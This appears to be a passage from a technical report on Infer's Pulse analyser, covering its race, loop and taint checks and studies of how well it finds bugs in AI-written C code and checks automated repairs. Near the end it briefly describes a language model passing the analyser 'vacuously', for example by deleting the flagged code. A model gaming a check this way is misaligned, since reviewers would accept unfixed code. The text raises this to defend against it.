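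Gorogiannis and colleagues describe the result as an under-approximation of an over-approximation. Ignoring the conditions adds executions that the real program may not have, and every reported race can happen within this larger set. Pulse, by contrast, is meant to describe only executions of the real program.

The assumption about conditions suits code that puts a lock around a whole operation, which was the usual style in Facebook's Android apps. Some code instead relies on a condition to keep threads from interfering with each other, for example by writing to an object only while no other thread can reach it. In such code, RacerD can report a race that never happens.

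If one method reads `d.value` and another writes it, where `d` is a parameter of each method, RacerD assumes that some caller passes the same object to both. A report therefore shows only that the class is unsafe for such a caller, and the program under review may not contain one.

RacerD also treats all the locks in a program as a single lock, so it misses races between threads that access the same data while holding different locks.

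The theorem covers a modified analyser called RacerDX, which made 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD in tests on Java projects. The theorem therefore does not cover some of RacerD's reports, though they may still be correct. Even so, Gorogiannis and colleagues cite more than 2,500 races that Facebook's developers fixed after RacerD found them.

There is much less evidence about missed races. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) write in *RacerD* that only three missed races had been found in production in a year. But races depend on timing and are hard to notice, so this figure doesn't measure recall.

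### Infinite loops and infinite recursion

A program that hangs never stops with an error, so an ordinary Pulse search doesn't report it. Pulse∞, the extension that Vanegue and colleagues built, instead tries to prove that a program can run forever. One of their examples, slightly reformatted, shows how:

```c
void hang(int y) {
    int x = 0;
    while (y < 100) {
        if (y < 50)
            x++;
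        else
            y++;
    }
}
```

If `y` starts at 10, every pass increments `x` and leaves `y` alone, so `y` never reaches 100.

When the analysis returns to the top of the loop, Pulse∞ compares the conditions on the current path with those from the previous pass. Both passes have the conditions `y < 100` and `y < 50`, and `y` hasn't changed. The path has returned to where it started, forming a shape called a lasso, so Pulse∞ reports an infinite loop. If `y` starts at 60, each pass changes `y`, so the next pass tests a new value and there is no lasso.

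The comparison leaves out `x` because its value changes on every pass but doesn't affect which path the program takes next. If `x` were included, the comparison would never find a repeated state. Ordinary incorrectness logic doesn't allow a proof to discard a value in this way, but Pulse∞ uses a related logic, UNTER, that does. To prove that a loop can run forever, it is enough to show that every state satisfying the conditions can lead to another state that satisfies them.

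Pulse normally simplifies conditions and discards those that are trivially true. In the loop `int i = 0; while (i < 20) p++;`, `i` is 0, so the solver would reduce the condition to `0 < 20` and discard it. Pulse∞ keeps a separate, unsimplified copy of each loop condition so that it can still make the comparison.

To detect infinite recursion, Pulse∞ checks whether a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, with the same arguments and the same contents in the memory reachable from them. Infinite recursion often crashes the program by exhausting its stack space.

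Vanegue and colleagues analysed more than 100 million lines of code, including proprietary code and 23 open-source projects. The Linux kernel, with 26 million lines, took 10 minutes and 35 seconds on a 32-core server. The multimedia toolkit MP4Box took 45 minutes despite having fewer than a million lines, so size alone doesn't determine the running time.

One of the bugs was in MP4Box. A function loops over the points of a drawing, and a `switch` statement moves the loop forward if the point has one of four known tags. The `switch` has no case for any other tag, so an unexpected tag keeps the loop on the same point forever. Bugs like this can be security problems. A similar one in OpenSSL, CVE-2022-0778, allowed remote connections to get stuck in an infinite loop.

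Besides the 280 loop alerts, there were 7 alerts for recursion in the open-source projects, one of which identified a bug. Some of the flagged loops were meant to run forever, such as one that waits for events in its own thread. The paper reports 203 false positives among all 287 alerts, although its figures for each project imply 212. Either way, more than 70% of the alerts were false positives.

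Vanegue and colleagues consider this number of alerts very small for so much code, and they could review every one by hand. The logic rules out false positives only if the analyser knows how library functions behave and what is true when the code starts. However, an infinite-loop alert is a much weaker reason to reject a change than a null-dereference alert from Pulse-X. Results also varied widely between projects. Five of the nine loop alerts in libxml2 were bugs, but only three of the 63 in Wireshark were.

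The recursion check did much better at Meta, which ran it for several weeks on changes to its code in Hack, a typed variant of PHP. The check stopped tens of infinitely recursive functions from entering the codebase, with "virtually no false positives".

Infer 1.3.0 includes the issue types `INFINITE_LOOP` and `INFINITE_RECURSION`, but the manual lists both as off by default. The option `--enable-issue-type` turns them on. Even with both on, a run that reports neither issue would not show that a program terminates, because Pulse∞ looks for proofs of non-termination.

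### Injection

In an injection attack, text from an untrusted user becomes part of a command. If a program pastes a user's name into a database query, a malicious "name" can change what the query does. This is SQL injection, second on the 2025 CWE list. Cross-site scripting, which is first, puts hostile code into a web page in much the same way.

Pulse can search for injection with taint analysis, which follows data from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where it could do harm. Infer used to have a separate checker for this, Quandary, but version 1.3.0 removed it in favour of Pulse. The user has to specify which functions are sources and sinks. A minimal configuration file might look like this:

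```json
{
  "pulse-taint-sources": [{ "procedure": "read_form_field" }],
  "pulse-taint-sinks": [{ "procedure": "run_query" }]
}
```

Pulse then reports a `TAINT_ERROR` if it finds a path on which a value returned by `read_form_field` reaches an argument of `run_query`. The user can also list sanitisers, which are functions that make data safe, for example by escaping quotation marks. Pulse treats a sanitiser's output as safe even if the sanitiser has a bug.

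A clean run is no evidence against injection unless Pulse has a suitable configuration. An AI-written change may also make an existing configuration out of date. For example, if an agent adds a helper that sends queries directly to the database, someone has to notice it and add it to the list of sinks.

Five of the top ten weaknesses (cross-site scripting, SQL injection, path traversal, operating-system command injection and code injection) involve untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation. Careful configuration can therefore help Pulse detect considerably more defects, but whoever writes the configuration has to know the program well.

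### Missing authorisation

Missing authorisation is fourth on the CWE list. A program has this defect if it carries out a request without checking that the user is allowed to make it:

```c
void delete_account(struct user *u, int id) {
    remove_record(id);
}
```

If any user can call this function, they can delete anyone else's account. The same code would be fine in a maintenance tool that only administrators can run, and nothing in the function shows which case applies.

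Infer's `topl` checker, which runs on top of Pulse, lets users describe forbidden sequences of events as a state machine. A team could write a rule that forbids calling `remove_record` without first calling `check_permission`. This would catch a missing check, but it would not catch a check for the wrong permission unless the rule distinguished between permissions. The person who writes the rule must already know which operations need permission.

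### Wrong results

The same difficulty affects every function that runs safely and returns the wrong answer. Suppose a model produced this sorting function:

```c
void sort(int *a, int n) {
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] < a[i - 1])
            a[i] = a[i - 1];
}
```

Given an array of `n` elements, the function stays in bounds, allocates nothing and always terminates. But it turns 12, 2, 4, 3 into 12, 12, 12, 12. Whenever an element is smaller than the one before it, the function copies the earlier element over it instead of swapping the two. A test that expects 2, 3, 4, 12 would fail, but none of Infer's memory, bounds, race or termination checks would report anything.

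No improvement to Pulse's search could fix this. The function correctly implements a running maximum, which replaces each element with the largest value so far, and it would be right if someone had asked for that. An analyser that receives only the code has to give the same result for both requests, so it must be wrong about one of them.

A human reviewer would use the function's name as a clue to what the programmer wanted. Pulse doesn't interpret names in this way, so its analysis would be the same if the function were called `running_max`.

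A reviewer can put the intention into the code as an assertion. Infer has an option for reporting failed assertions in C, `--pulse-report-assert`, which is off by default. The obvious assertion for a sorting function is that each element is at least as large as the one before:

```c
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    assert(a[i - 1] <= a[i]);
```

This assertion never fails, because 12, 12, 12, 12 is in order. A complete description of sorting also requires the result to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. A wrong program can therefore satisfy an incomplete description. Even with a complete one, Pulse might miss a failure because of its limits on loops and paths.

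Some functional mistakes produce code that an analyser can flag without knowing what the code is meant to do. If a C++ function calculates a discount, stores it in a variable and never uses it, Infer's `liveness` checker can report a dead store. The report is useful because the calculation is pointless whatever the function is for, but it doesn't show what the function should have done with the discount.

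When a change is supposed to leave behaviour alone, the old code can show what the new code should do. Infer 1.3.0 added Semdiff, a tool that compares two versions of a Python or Hack program and filters out differences in syntax that don't affect meaning. It can help a reviewer see whether a supposed tidying-up has changed anything else. New features have no old version to compare, so Semdiff can't help with them.

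### Which languages Pulse supports

All of these checks depend on Infer being able to read the language. Infer's page on Pulse lists the languages below, except for those that the release notes for version 1.3.0 describe as new:

| Language | Support |
|---|---|
| C, C++, Objective-C | Yes |
| Java | Yes |
| Hack | Yes |
| Erlang | Experimental |
| Python | New in 1.3.0, mainly for missing `await` |
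| Swift | New in 1.3.0, mainly for retain cycles |
| Rust | New in 1.3.0, experimental and unfinished |
| C# | No |

A retain cycle is a leak in which objects keep one another alive. The manual describes support for capturing Kotlin, but neither the manual nor the release notes mention JavaScript, TypeScript or Go.

Coding models probably write most of their code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which are among the most popular languages with human programmers. If so, Pulse can't analyse a large part of their code, and can check only a little of the rest.

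The gap matters less for memory errors, because these languages manage memory automatically. A program written purely in Python can't normally use a block of memory after freeing it. It can still crash by treating `None`, Python's closest equivalent of null, as an object, but the release notes don't list this as a purpose of the Python support.

What the Python support mainly looks for is a mistake like this:

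```python
async def close_account(user):
    delete_files(user)
    await delete_record(user)
```

If `delete_files` is also an `async` function, calling it without `await` only creates a task description that Python never runs, so the program deletes the record but leaves the files. Pulse can report this without a test or a specification because code that starts an asynchronous operation should nearly always wait for it.

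Rust's compiler already rejects most memory errors, but programmers can opt out of some of its guarantees with the keyword `unsafe`. This is one motivation for *A Static analysis for Rust in Infer* (Seijs, 2026). For now, C and C++ are the languages where memory errors are most common and Pulse's support is mature.

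## What Pulse found and missed in AI-written C code

Researchers have tested Pulse on AI-written C code. Learning what it missed is harder than running it, because someone has to look for bugs in another way and compare the results.

### Regenerated functions in real projects

In *Whose fault is it anyway?* (2024), Lin, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for functions in open-source C projects. They removed a function, gave a model about 100 lines of code from either side, the function's header and a comment describing its job, and asked the model to write the function. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote five versions. The researchers inserted the versions that compiled into the original projects, ran Pulse, and reviewed the code by hand for null dereferences, memory leaks and use-after-free errors. They did not check whether the functions did what the comments described.

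One set contained 53 functions with no known past bugs, which the researchers picked at random from functions that handle pointers in five projects. The results were:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Versions requested | 265 | 265 |
| Versions that compiled | 211 | 218 |
| Manifest bugs | 84 | 75 |
| Manifest bugs per 100 compiled versions | 40 | 34 |
| Latent bugs | 99 | 107 |

(The figures for individual projects add up to only 206 compiled versions for GPT-3.5, which would make its rate 41.)

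About two-thirds of the manifest bugs were leaks and the rest were null dereferences. Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's code checks pointers thoroughly before using them, even where unnecessary. Avoiding a leak is harder because it requires knowing which blocks the rest of the program has allocated and which code should free them. Both models wrote safer code when the surrounding lines contained a similar function whose memory handling they could copy.

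These rates can't be generalised to all AI-written C, because 34 of the 53 functions came from one project, the multimedia toolkit GPAC. The 218 versions are also much weaker evidence than 218 different functions would be, since five versions of one function can repeat the same mistake. In the messaging project NanoNNG, all 21 compiled versions counted as buggy.

The other set contained 49 functions from 19 projects in which people had previously found vulnerabilities. Only 86 versions from GPT-3.5 and 84 from GPT-4o compiled. Lin and colleagues report bug rates of 52% and 55% and conclude that more than half of the compiled versions were unsafe, but their counts don't support this.

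GPT-3.5's versions contained 52 bugs: 33 repeats of the original bug and 19 new ones. The paper seems to have printed this count as a percentage, since the actual rate is 60 bugs per 100 versions. GPT-4o's figure of 55% matches its 46 bugs in 84 versions. Neither rate is the share of versions with a bug, because one version can repeat the original bug and add a new one. For example, in OpenNDS, a program that controls access to public networks, GPT-3.5 produced five compiled versions with ten bugs in total.

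The counts for each project set limits on that share, if each version counts at most once as a repeat and once as a new bug. Between 39 and 47 of GPT-3.5's 86 versions were buggy (45% to 55%), so more than half may have been unsafe. For GPT-4o, the range was 27 to 40 of 84 versions (32% to 48%), which is less than half.

### Two bugs that depend on the rest of the program

OpenNDS keeps a list of connected clients, and one of the removed functions frees a client's memory. In simplified form, a model wrote this replacement:

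```c
void free_client(t_client *c) {
    free(c->ip);
    free(c->mac);
    free(c->hid);
    free(c->cid);
    free(c->token);
    free(c);
}
```

The structure has another field, `cpi_query`, which also points to an allocated block. The function frees the structure without freeing that block, so the program loses its pointer to it. The function looks carefully written, and it is better than an earlier human-written version, which freed the structure and none of the blocks its fields pointed to. But a reviewer would have to know the definition of `t_client` to notice the leak.

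Pulse found this leak but reported it at the end of `client_list_add_client`, a human-written function that creates clients and indirectly calls the new code. This is probably because nothing inside `free_client` shows that `cpi_query` leads to an allocated block. A reviewer who looked only at reports in the AI-written function would have missed the leak.

The other example comes from GPAC. The model wrote `add_sample`, and the code that calls it already existed. Simplified, with shorter names, the two functions are:

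```c
void add_sample(const char *data, int length) {
    char *packet = new_packet(length);
    if (packet == NULL) return;
    memcpy(packet, data, length);
}

void show_frame(READER *r) {
    add_sample(r->svg_data, r->svg_size);
    free(r->svg_data);
    r->svg_data = NULL;
    r->svg_size = 0;
}
```

`memcpy` copies bytes from one place to another and needs two valid pointers. On its own, `add_sample` has only a latent error, which occurs if `data` is null, so Pulse reports nothing.

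GPAC calls `show_frame` in a loop. The first pass supplies valid data, frees it and sets the pointer to null. If nothing supplies new data before the next pass, `add_sample` receives null. Two passes are within Pulse's loop limit, so Pulse found the error and reported it in the function that contains the loop.

In this simplified code, the length is also zero on the second pass. Copying zero bytes from a null pointer usually does nothing, but it is undefined behaviour in the C standard up to C23. Pulse's report is therefore correct that the code breaks a rule, even if this call might never crash.

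The functions that GPT-4o wrote for the 53 tasks had more latent bugs than manifest ones, so running Pulse again after merging is important. This takes longer than checking one function, but for GPAC, which has 690,000 lines, the whole process took no more than 12 minutes.

### How many of these bugs did Pulse miss?

Lin and colleagues ran Pulse as part of SILC, a tool they built to make AI-written functions safer to merge. When Pulse reports an error caused by combining the new function with the old code, SILC puts a wrapper around the call so the program avoids the failing path. In the OpenNDS example, the wrapper frees the memory block that the code had left unfreed.

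SILC dealt with every bug that Pulse reported. It failed only when Pulse reported nothing and the manual review found a bug. The paper doesn't print the number of misses, but its success rates reveal them:

| Project | Model | Manifest bugs | SILC's success rate | Bugs Pulse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAC | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 92% | 4 |
| GPAC | GPT-4o | 42 | 88% | 5 |
| OpenSSL | GPT-3.5 | 24 | 75% | 6 |
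| OpenSSL | GPT-4o | 22 | 73% | 6 |
| NanoNNG | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| NanoNNG | GPT-4o | 11 | 100% | 0 |

Pulse found 88% of the 84 bugs on the researchers' list from GPT-3.5, missing about 10. It found 85% of the 75 from GPT-4o, missing about 11.

The same calculation for the historically vulnerable functions gives 6 misses out of 52 and 2 out of 46. All six GPT-3.5 misses were in GPAC, where Pulse found only one of seven bugs, so a high average can hide poor results on one project.

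These percentages probably overstate Pulse's recall by a wide margin, mainly because of how the researchers compiled the list. For the 53 functions, they confirmed bugs by using Pulse and by comparing how each new function handled pointers with how the original did. The list would therefore normally include any real bug that Pulse reported, but it includes a bug that Pulse missed only if a person noticed it. If the list contains only half of the real bugs and Pulse missed the other half, its recall on GPT-3.5's code was 44% rather than 88%.

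Comparing a new function with its original is a good way to spot a forgotten `free`. It works less well for mistakes that the original also contains, or for mistakes in a version that solves the problem differently.

The list also covers only the three kinds of bug that SILC supports, all of which Pulse looks for. If a model's code wrote past the end of an array and Pulse reported nothing, that didn't count as a miss. The researchers chose projects whose build commands worked with Pulse, so the test left out most of the capture problems that can make a clean run meaningless.

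Lin and colleagues say they validated all results by hand, but they don't say how many of Pulse's reports they rejected. Their study therefore can't show how often Pulse's reports on AI-written code are false.

### Small programs written from scratch

In the 2026 journal version of their study, Dolcetti and colleagues counted false reports. They adapted 100 beginner-level Python tasks to C and gave them to four open models: Gemma 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral 8x7B. All four models produced code that compiled for 89 of the tasks, which gave 356 programs. The researchers ran unit tests on each program and analysed it with Infer, using both Pulse and the buffer overrun checker.

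| Model | No report from Infer | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 85 of 89 (96%) | 41 of 89 (46%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 of 89 (94%) | 52 of 89 (58%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 82 of 89 (92%) | 58 of 89 (65%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77 of 89 (87%) | 50 of 89 (56%) |
| Total | 328 of 356 (92%) | 201 of 356 (56%) |

Gemma had the most programs that Pulse did not flag but the fewest that passed the tests, so ranking the models by unflagged programs would have put the least correct one first.

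A clean run also revealed little about correctness. Of the 356 programs, 155 did not pass the tests, but Infer reported something in only 28. If all 28 were among the failures, 127 of the 328 programs without a report (39%) also failed. If none of them were, 155 of the 328 (47%) failed. The overall failure rate was 44%, so a clean run could have lowered the chance of failure by five percentage points at most.

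Most of the failures were wrong answers, which Infer doesn't check for. Of the programs that failed, 139 gave a wrong result on at least one test, 12 crashed or ran out of time, and 4 didn't compile with the tests. Each task had only a few tests, so some of the 201 programs that passed may also be wrong.

A report from Infer was much more informative than the absence of one. Infer reported 44 issues, and the researchers judged 39 of them (89%) to be real. Of the five false positives, three were reports of buffer overruns, one of an uninitialised value and one of a leak. Null dereferences were the most common kind of issue and the only kind that appeared in the code of all four models.

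The researchers reviewed only Infer's reports, so nobody knows how many memory errors it missed. The models also had few chances to make such errors in these tasks, because the test code often supplied the arrays and output buffers. This may partly explain why Infer reported issues in only 8% of these programs, while Lin and colleagues found manifest bugs much more often in functions from real projects.

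### Memory errors in code from newer models

Both studies used models that newer ones now outperform. More recent studies still find many memory errors in AI-written C and C++, though they used other tools.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which add checks that report certain errors as a program runs. The sanitizers reported an error in 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. Many problems had no tests to run. Among programs run on at least one test, the shares were 15.5% and 4.3%. After allowing for program length and test results, the odds of an error were roughly twice as high for AI-written programs.

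Heap buffer overflows were about ten times as frequent in the AI-written programs as in the human-written ones, and signed integer overflows were about eight times as frequent. Pulse has no issue type for either error, which is a problem for anyone relying on it.

Two static analysers didn't reveal the difference. Cppcheck, which is widely used, flagged 34% to 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones. Clang-tidy flagged human code much more often than AI-written code. Neither tool is Infer, which includes Pulse, so Pulse might have done better. But these results suggest that the number of static-analysis reports is an unreliable way to compare the safety of two bodies of code.

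*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) presents a collection of 86,726 AI-written programs that didn't compile or that failed with an error when run. Seven models wrote them, including GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss-120b. The collection contains 9,135 C programs and 5,605 C++ programs with runtime errors. It includes only failures, so these counts don't show how often the models fail, and not every runtime error is a memory error. The paper reports that the code often lacked basic input checks and memory-safety checks, even when a larger commercial model had written it.

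*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) used the static analyser CodeQL and reports defect rates of 28% for Qwen2.5, 35% for DeepSeek Coder and 49% for CodeLlama. Common findings included unchecked results from `scanf`, which reads input, and unsafe uses of `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking whether it fits. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) also reports a substantial number of weaknesses in C and C++ code from several models, found with CodeQL and two other static tools. These tool findings are unconfirmed, and Pulse isn't designed to report many of them.

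None of these studies tested a current frontier model. These models may make far fewer memory errors, especially if they can compile and run their code before submitting it. GPT-4o's rate of 34 bugs per 100 functions is therefore useful for a worked example but a poor predictor of the bug rate in code written today.

### How many known bugs does Infer miss?

If Pulse's recall on the SILC bugs overstates its ability to find bugs, tests on bugs that people found without Infer's help should give a fairer estimate. The available tests show much lower recall, but each has its own problems.

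In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran five static analysers on Magma, a benchmark of 112 known bugs in seven open-source programs. The benchmark's developers chose the bugs without regard to how people had found them. A simple automatic comparison counted a bug as found if an analyser reported a similar kind of bug in the right function. By that measure, the analysers found 40 of the bugs. Two researchers then read all 424 reports in the affected functions and decided whether each one described the known bug well enough for a reviewer to recognise it.

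Only 35 reports described the bugs they were counted as finding, and they covered 12 bugs. CodeQL found eight and Infer found two. The automatic comparison had overstated the number of bugs found more than threefold, which is a reason to distrust any recall figure calculated without checking what the reports describe.

Infer's score of two out of 112 does not measure Pulse's recall on null dereferences, leaks and uses after free. Hassler and colleagues attribute the low score partly to Infer's limited detection of bounds errors. They also used Infer 1.1.0, which dates from March 2021 and still contained the old engine, so it is unclear how much Pulse contributed to the result. The bugs were also serious ones in mature software and had survived whatever checks the projects already used.

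*LeakGuard* (2025) covers only leaks, which Pulse does look for. It introduces a new leak detector and compares it with other tools on the leak examples in Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs. Infer found 320 of 1,364 leaks, a recall of 23%. It also reported leaks in 250 of 1,364 examples that had none. The result comes from the developers of a rival tool and predates Infer 1.3.0, but the recall is close to that of Pulse-X, which found four of 15 old OpenSSL bugs.

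Tang and colleagues ran the largest test, using snapshots of C and C++ projects that often didn't build properly. They counted a snapshot as flagged if Infer reported anything in the files that the vulnerability's fix had changed. Infer 1.3.0 flagged 8.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 8.9% of the fixed ones. Among the snapshots with no report, 50% were vulnerable, the same share as in the whole sample, so a clean run gave no information about whether the known vulnerability was present. Version 1.2.0 did somewhat better, flagging 10.2% of vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of fixed ones.

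Even the 8.5% overstates Infer's success, because a report could count even if it was unrelated to the vulnerability. The researchers read 620 Infer findings from cases where the tools' scores had changed most, and only two involved a line that the fix had altered. However, the sample included vulnerabilities that no memory analyser could find, such as missing permission checks, and Infer did not analyse much of the code because the captures were incomplete.

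| Test | Bugs | Infer's result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 159 in functions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Found 87% | Pulse helped to compile the list |
| *LeakGuard* | 1,364 artificial leaks | Found 23% | Small artificial programs |
| Tang and colleagues | 9,761 vulnerable snapshots | Flagged 8.5% | Many partial captures and many kinds of vulnerability |
| Hassler and colleagues | 112 known bugs | Found 2% | Old version, many bounds errors |

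Such a wide range is common in this field. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found that researchers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. It adds that nobody has a complete list of the bugs in real systems, so statistics such as recall are hard to establish.

The way a bug is written can also affect whether Infer finds it. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had language models write small Java programs with known bugs and then rewrite them without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs. An analyser should give the same result for both versions, and inconsistent results exposed four faulty rules in Infer. Recall measured on human-written bugs may therefore not apply to AI-written code, even for bugs of the same kind.

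### What a clean run is worth

A clean run should lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that a function has a bug. The size of the change depends on how common bugs were to begin with and on Pulse's recall.

Suppose that 34% of functions have a memory bug, the rate for GPT-4o in the 53 tasks, and that Pulse raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 functions, 340 have a bug and 660 don't. With a recall of 85%, Pulse reports 289 of the buggy functions and misses 51. It reports nothing for 711 functions, and 51 of those (7%) have a bug.

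If *p* is the share of functions with a bug and *r* is the recall, the chance of a bug after a clean run is

```
p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p))
```

If Pulse had the same recall as it did on OpenSSL, four out of 15, it would report only 91 of the 340 buggy functions. Of the 909 functions with no report, 249 (27%) would have a bug. If the bugs were of a kind that Pulse doesn't check for, such as out-of-bounds writes, its recall would be zero, and a function with no report would still have a 34% chance of having a bug.

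The table also gives the results for a better model that puts a bug in only 5% of its functions:

| Recall | Chance of a bug after a clean run, if 34% had one before | If 5% had one before |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 4 in 15 | 27% | 3.7% |
| 0 (unchecked kind) | 34% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that each buggy function contains one bug, that the recall figure applies to the mix of bugs in the code, and that Pulse has analysed all the code. The 34% and the 85% come from the same list of bugs. If reviewers overlooked some, the true bug rate may be higher and the true recall lower, either of which would make a clean run less reassuring than the calculation suggests.

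Pulse can also flag harmless functions. This leaves fewer of them in the group with no report, so bugs make up a larger share of that group. If Pulse missed bugs and flagged harmless code at the rates Infer did on the Juliet leaks, a clean run would lower the chance of a bug only from 34% to 33%.

With those same results, a report would raise the chance of a bug from 34% to 40%, too small an increase to justify rejecting code. Another reason for caution is that *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) labelled 364 warnings from CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck on the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the multimedia library Libav, and found only 45 real bugs. Those figures combine three tools and include buffer overflows, so Infer's share of true reports could be much higher. It was 89% on the small AI-written programs, which a reviewer could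 check easily.

A reviewer can check a false report by reading the path it describes, which takes some time, but a missed bug produces no report to check. Pulse would have to find 98% of the buggy functions to bring the chance of a bug from 34% down to 1%. It found a smaller share than that even on a list of bugs it had helped to compile.

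## Using the analyser to accept or reject repairs

When Pulse reports a bug in AI-written code, the natural next step is to ask the model to fix it. If the report disappears, the analyser that rejected the code now accepts it. A repair loop automates this:

1. Run Infer on the code and save the reports.
2. Give the model a report, including the path that leads to the error.
3. Ask for a revised version and analyse it.
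4. Accept the revision if the original report is gone and no new one has appeared. Otherwise, go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The command `infer reportdiff` makes the comparison in step 4. It takes the reports from before and after a change and sorts the issues into introduced, fixed and preexisting.

*InferFix* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early loop of this kind at Microsoft. Infer checked Java and C# code for null dereferences, resource leaks and thread-safety violations. A version of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was trained on past fixes and proposed patches. Each patch had to compile, pass the project's tests and remove Infer's report. The model's first patch was identical to the developer's own fix for 59.5% of the null dereferences in Java and 71.2% of the resource leaks. But the loop used Infer's old engine and also relied on tests, so it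 is weak evidence of how well Pulse works on its own.

### EffFix

EffFix is a repair tool that uses Pulse in place of tests. Zhang, Costea and colleagues (2023), in *Patch Space Exploration using Static Analysis Feedback*, explain it with a function from OpenSSL, simplified here:

```c
VERIFY_PARAM *new_param(void) {
    VERIFY_PARAM *p = OPENSSL_malloc(sizeof(VERIFY_PARAM));
    memset(p, 0, sizeof(VERIFY_PARAM));
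    return p;
}
```

If the allocation fails, `memset` writes to a null pointer. A correct patch inserts `if (p == NULL) return NULL;` before that line.

Zhang and colleagues say a patch should remove the reported bug, introduce no new ones, change only the path on which the bug occurs, and handle the error in a way that suits the program. Pulse can help check the first three requirements. For the fourth, EffFix offers several patches and lets a developer choose.

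The test for the first demand uses the summary of the patched function. If *F* is that summary and *b* is the original bug, the condition is

```
for every entry e in F:  if path(e) ⇒ path(b), then exit(e) = ok
```

In `new_param`, the bug occurs on the path where `p` is null. With the correct patch, the entry for that path ends in *ok* with a null return value. A useless patch such as `if (false) return NULL;` leaves the entry ending in an error.

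The condition is also true if the summary has no entry for the failing path. This can happen when a patch adds branches and Pulse reaches its disjunct limit. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit with one null dereference in OpenSSL 3.0.0. Once they applied patches, Pulse could miss the bug even if a patch had not fixed it, so the results for that bug were unreliable.

EffFix builds patches from a grammar of simple commands instead of using a language model. Each patch either inserts a command or disables an existing line. Every grammar rule has two probabilities, one for reaching the right path and one for having the right effect on memory. When a patch comes close to fixing the bug, EffFix makes the rules that produced it more likely. Suppose the right patch is `if (a == -1) free(p1);`. `if (true) free(p1);` frees the right block but on too many paths, while `if (a <= -1) free(p2);`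 has nearly the right condition but frees the wrong block. EffFix gives both a partial reward, which steers the search towards a combination of the two.

Many patches differ only in wording. In `new_param`, `if (!p) return NULL;` and `if (p == NULL) return p;` have the same effect on every path. EffFix groups patches by their path conditions, by whether each path ends in an error, and by which memory cells they allocate and free. It then checks only the smallest patch in each group. In the later version of the study, an average of 37.8 accepted patches per bug fell into 5.2 groups, so a person also has less to read. But the grouping is based on the heap, so patches in the same group may still make the program behave differently.

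### How many accepted patches were correct

A patch that the checking tool accepts is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. In the 2023 study, EffFix found a plausible patch for 24 of 27 bugs and a correct one for 19. Zhang, Costea and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version in a journal as *EffFix*, with more bugs and less favourable results:

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
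|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 33 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 24 | 28 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 19 | 19 |
| Leaks with a correct patch | 15 of 20 | 13 of 24 |
| Null dereferences with a correct patch | 4 of 7 | 6 of 9 |

(The abstract of the 2025 version gives a fix rate of 66% for leaks, but the counts in the article give 54%.)

For five bugs in the first version and nine in the second, every EffFix patch that Pulse accepted was therefore incorrect. These are 21% and 32% of the bugs with a plausible patch. The researchers judged correctness by inspecting the patches, using the developers' own fixes as a guide for OpenSSL and Linux. They counted a bug as fixed if EffFix found any correct patch for it, so a loop that stopped at the first plausible patch could fix fewer bugs.

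The OpenSSL example shows how a patch can remove a report and still be wrong. One candidate inserts this line before `memset`:

```c
p = app_malloc(sizeof(VERIFY_PARAM));
```

This `app_malloc` stops the program if it can't allocate memory, so `p` is never null at `memset` and the null dereference is gone. But when the first allocation succeeds, the new line overwrites the only pointer to its block. The patch therefore leaks memory on a path that used to work, which violates the second and third demands.

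Putting `if (p == NULL)` in front of the new line solves that problem. The patch now affects only the failing path and leaks nothing, and the 2023 paper counts it as correct. But when memory runs out, it ends the whole program, while the patch that returns null lets the caller decide what to do. For a server, that could mean an outage instead of one failed request. Pulse's analysis gives no basis for choosing between the two patches.

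Returning null could also move the crash into one of `new_param`'s callers, which may not check for null because the original function never returned it. The 2023 study therefore distinguishes patches that fix the bug within the function from those that also pass an analysis of the whole program. A repair loop that analyses only the edited function would miss such a crash.

Analysing the patched code again is especially important for leaks, because a `free` in the wrong place creates a worse bug. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the video encoder x264, where a function leaked a block of memory if loading a library failed. SAVER, an older repair tool, inserted a `free` that ran whether or not the loading had failed. This removed the leak, but after a successful load the function then used the freed block. EffFix freed the block only when loading failed, even though the `if` statement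 that checked for failure was hidden inside nested macros.

### Changes the analyser doesn't notice

EffFix makes very small edits. A language model may rewrite a whole file, so it has many more chances to change something unrelated to the report.

A fix might pass the static analyser "vacuously". In the extreme case, the model deletes the code that caused the warning. Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, therefore added a second check to their tool, CORE. CORE uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate ten revisions of a flagged file and discards those that the analyser still flags. GPT-4 then compares each remaining revision with the original and scores it from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

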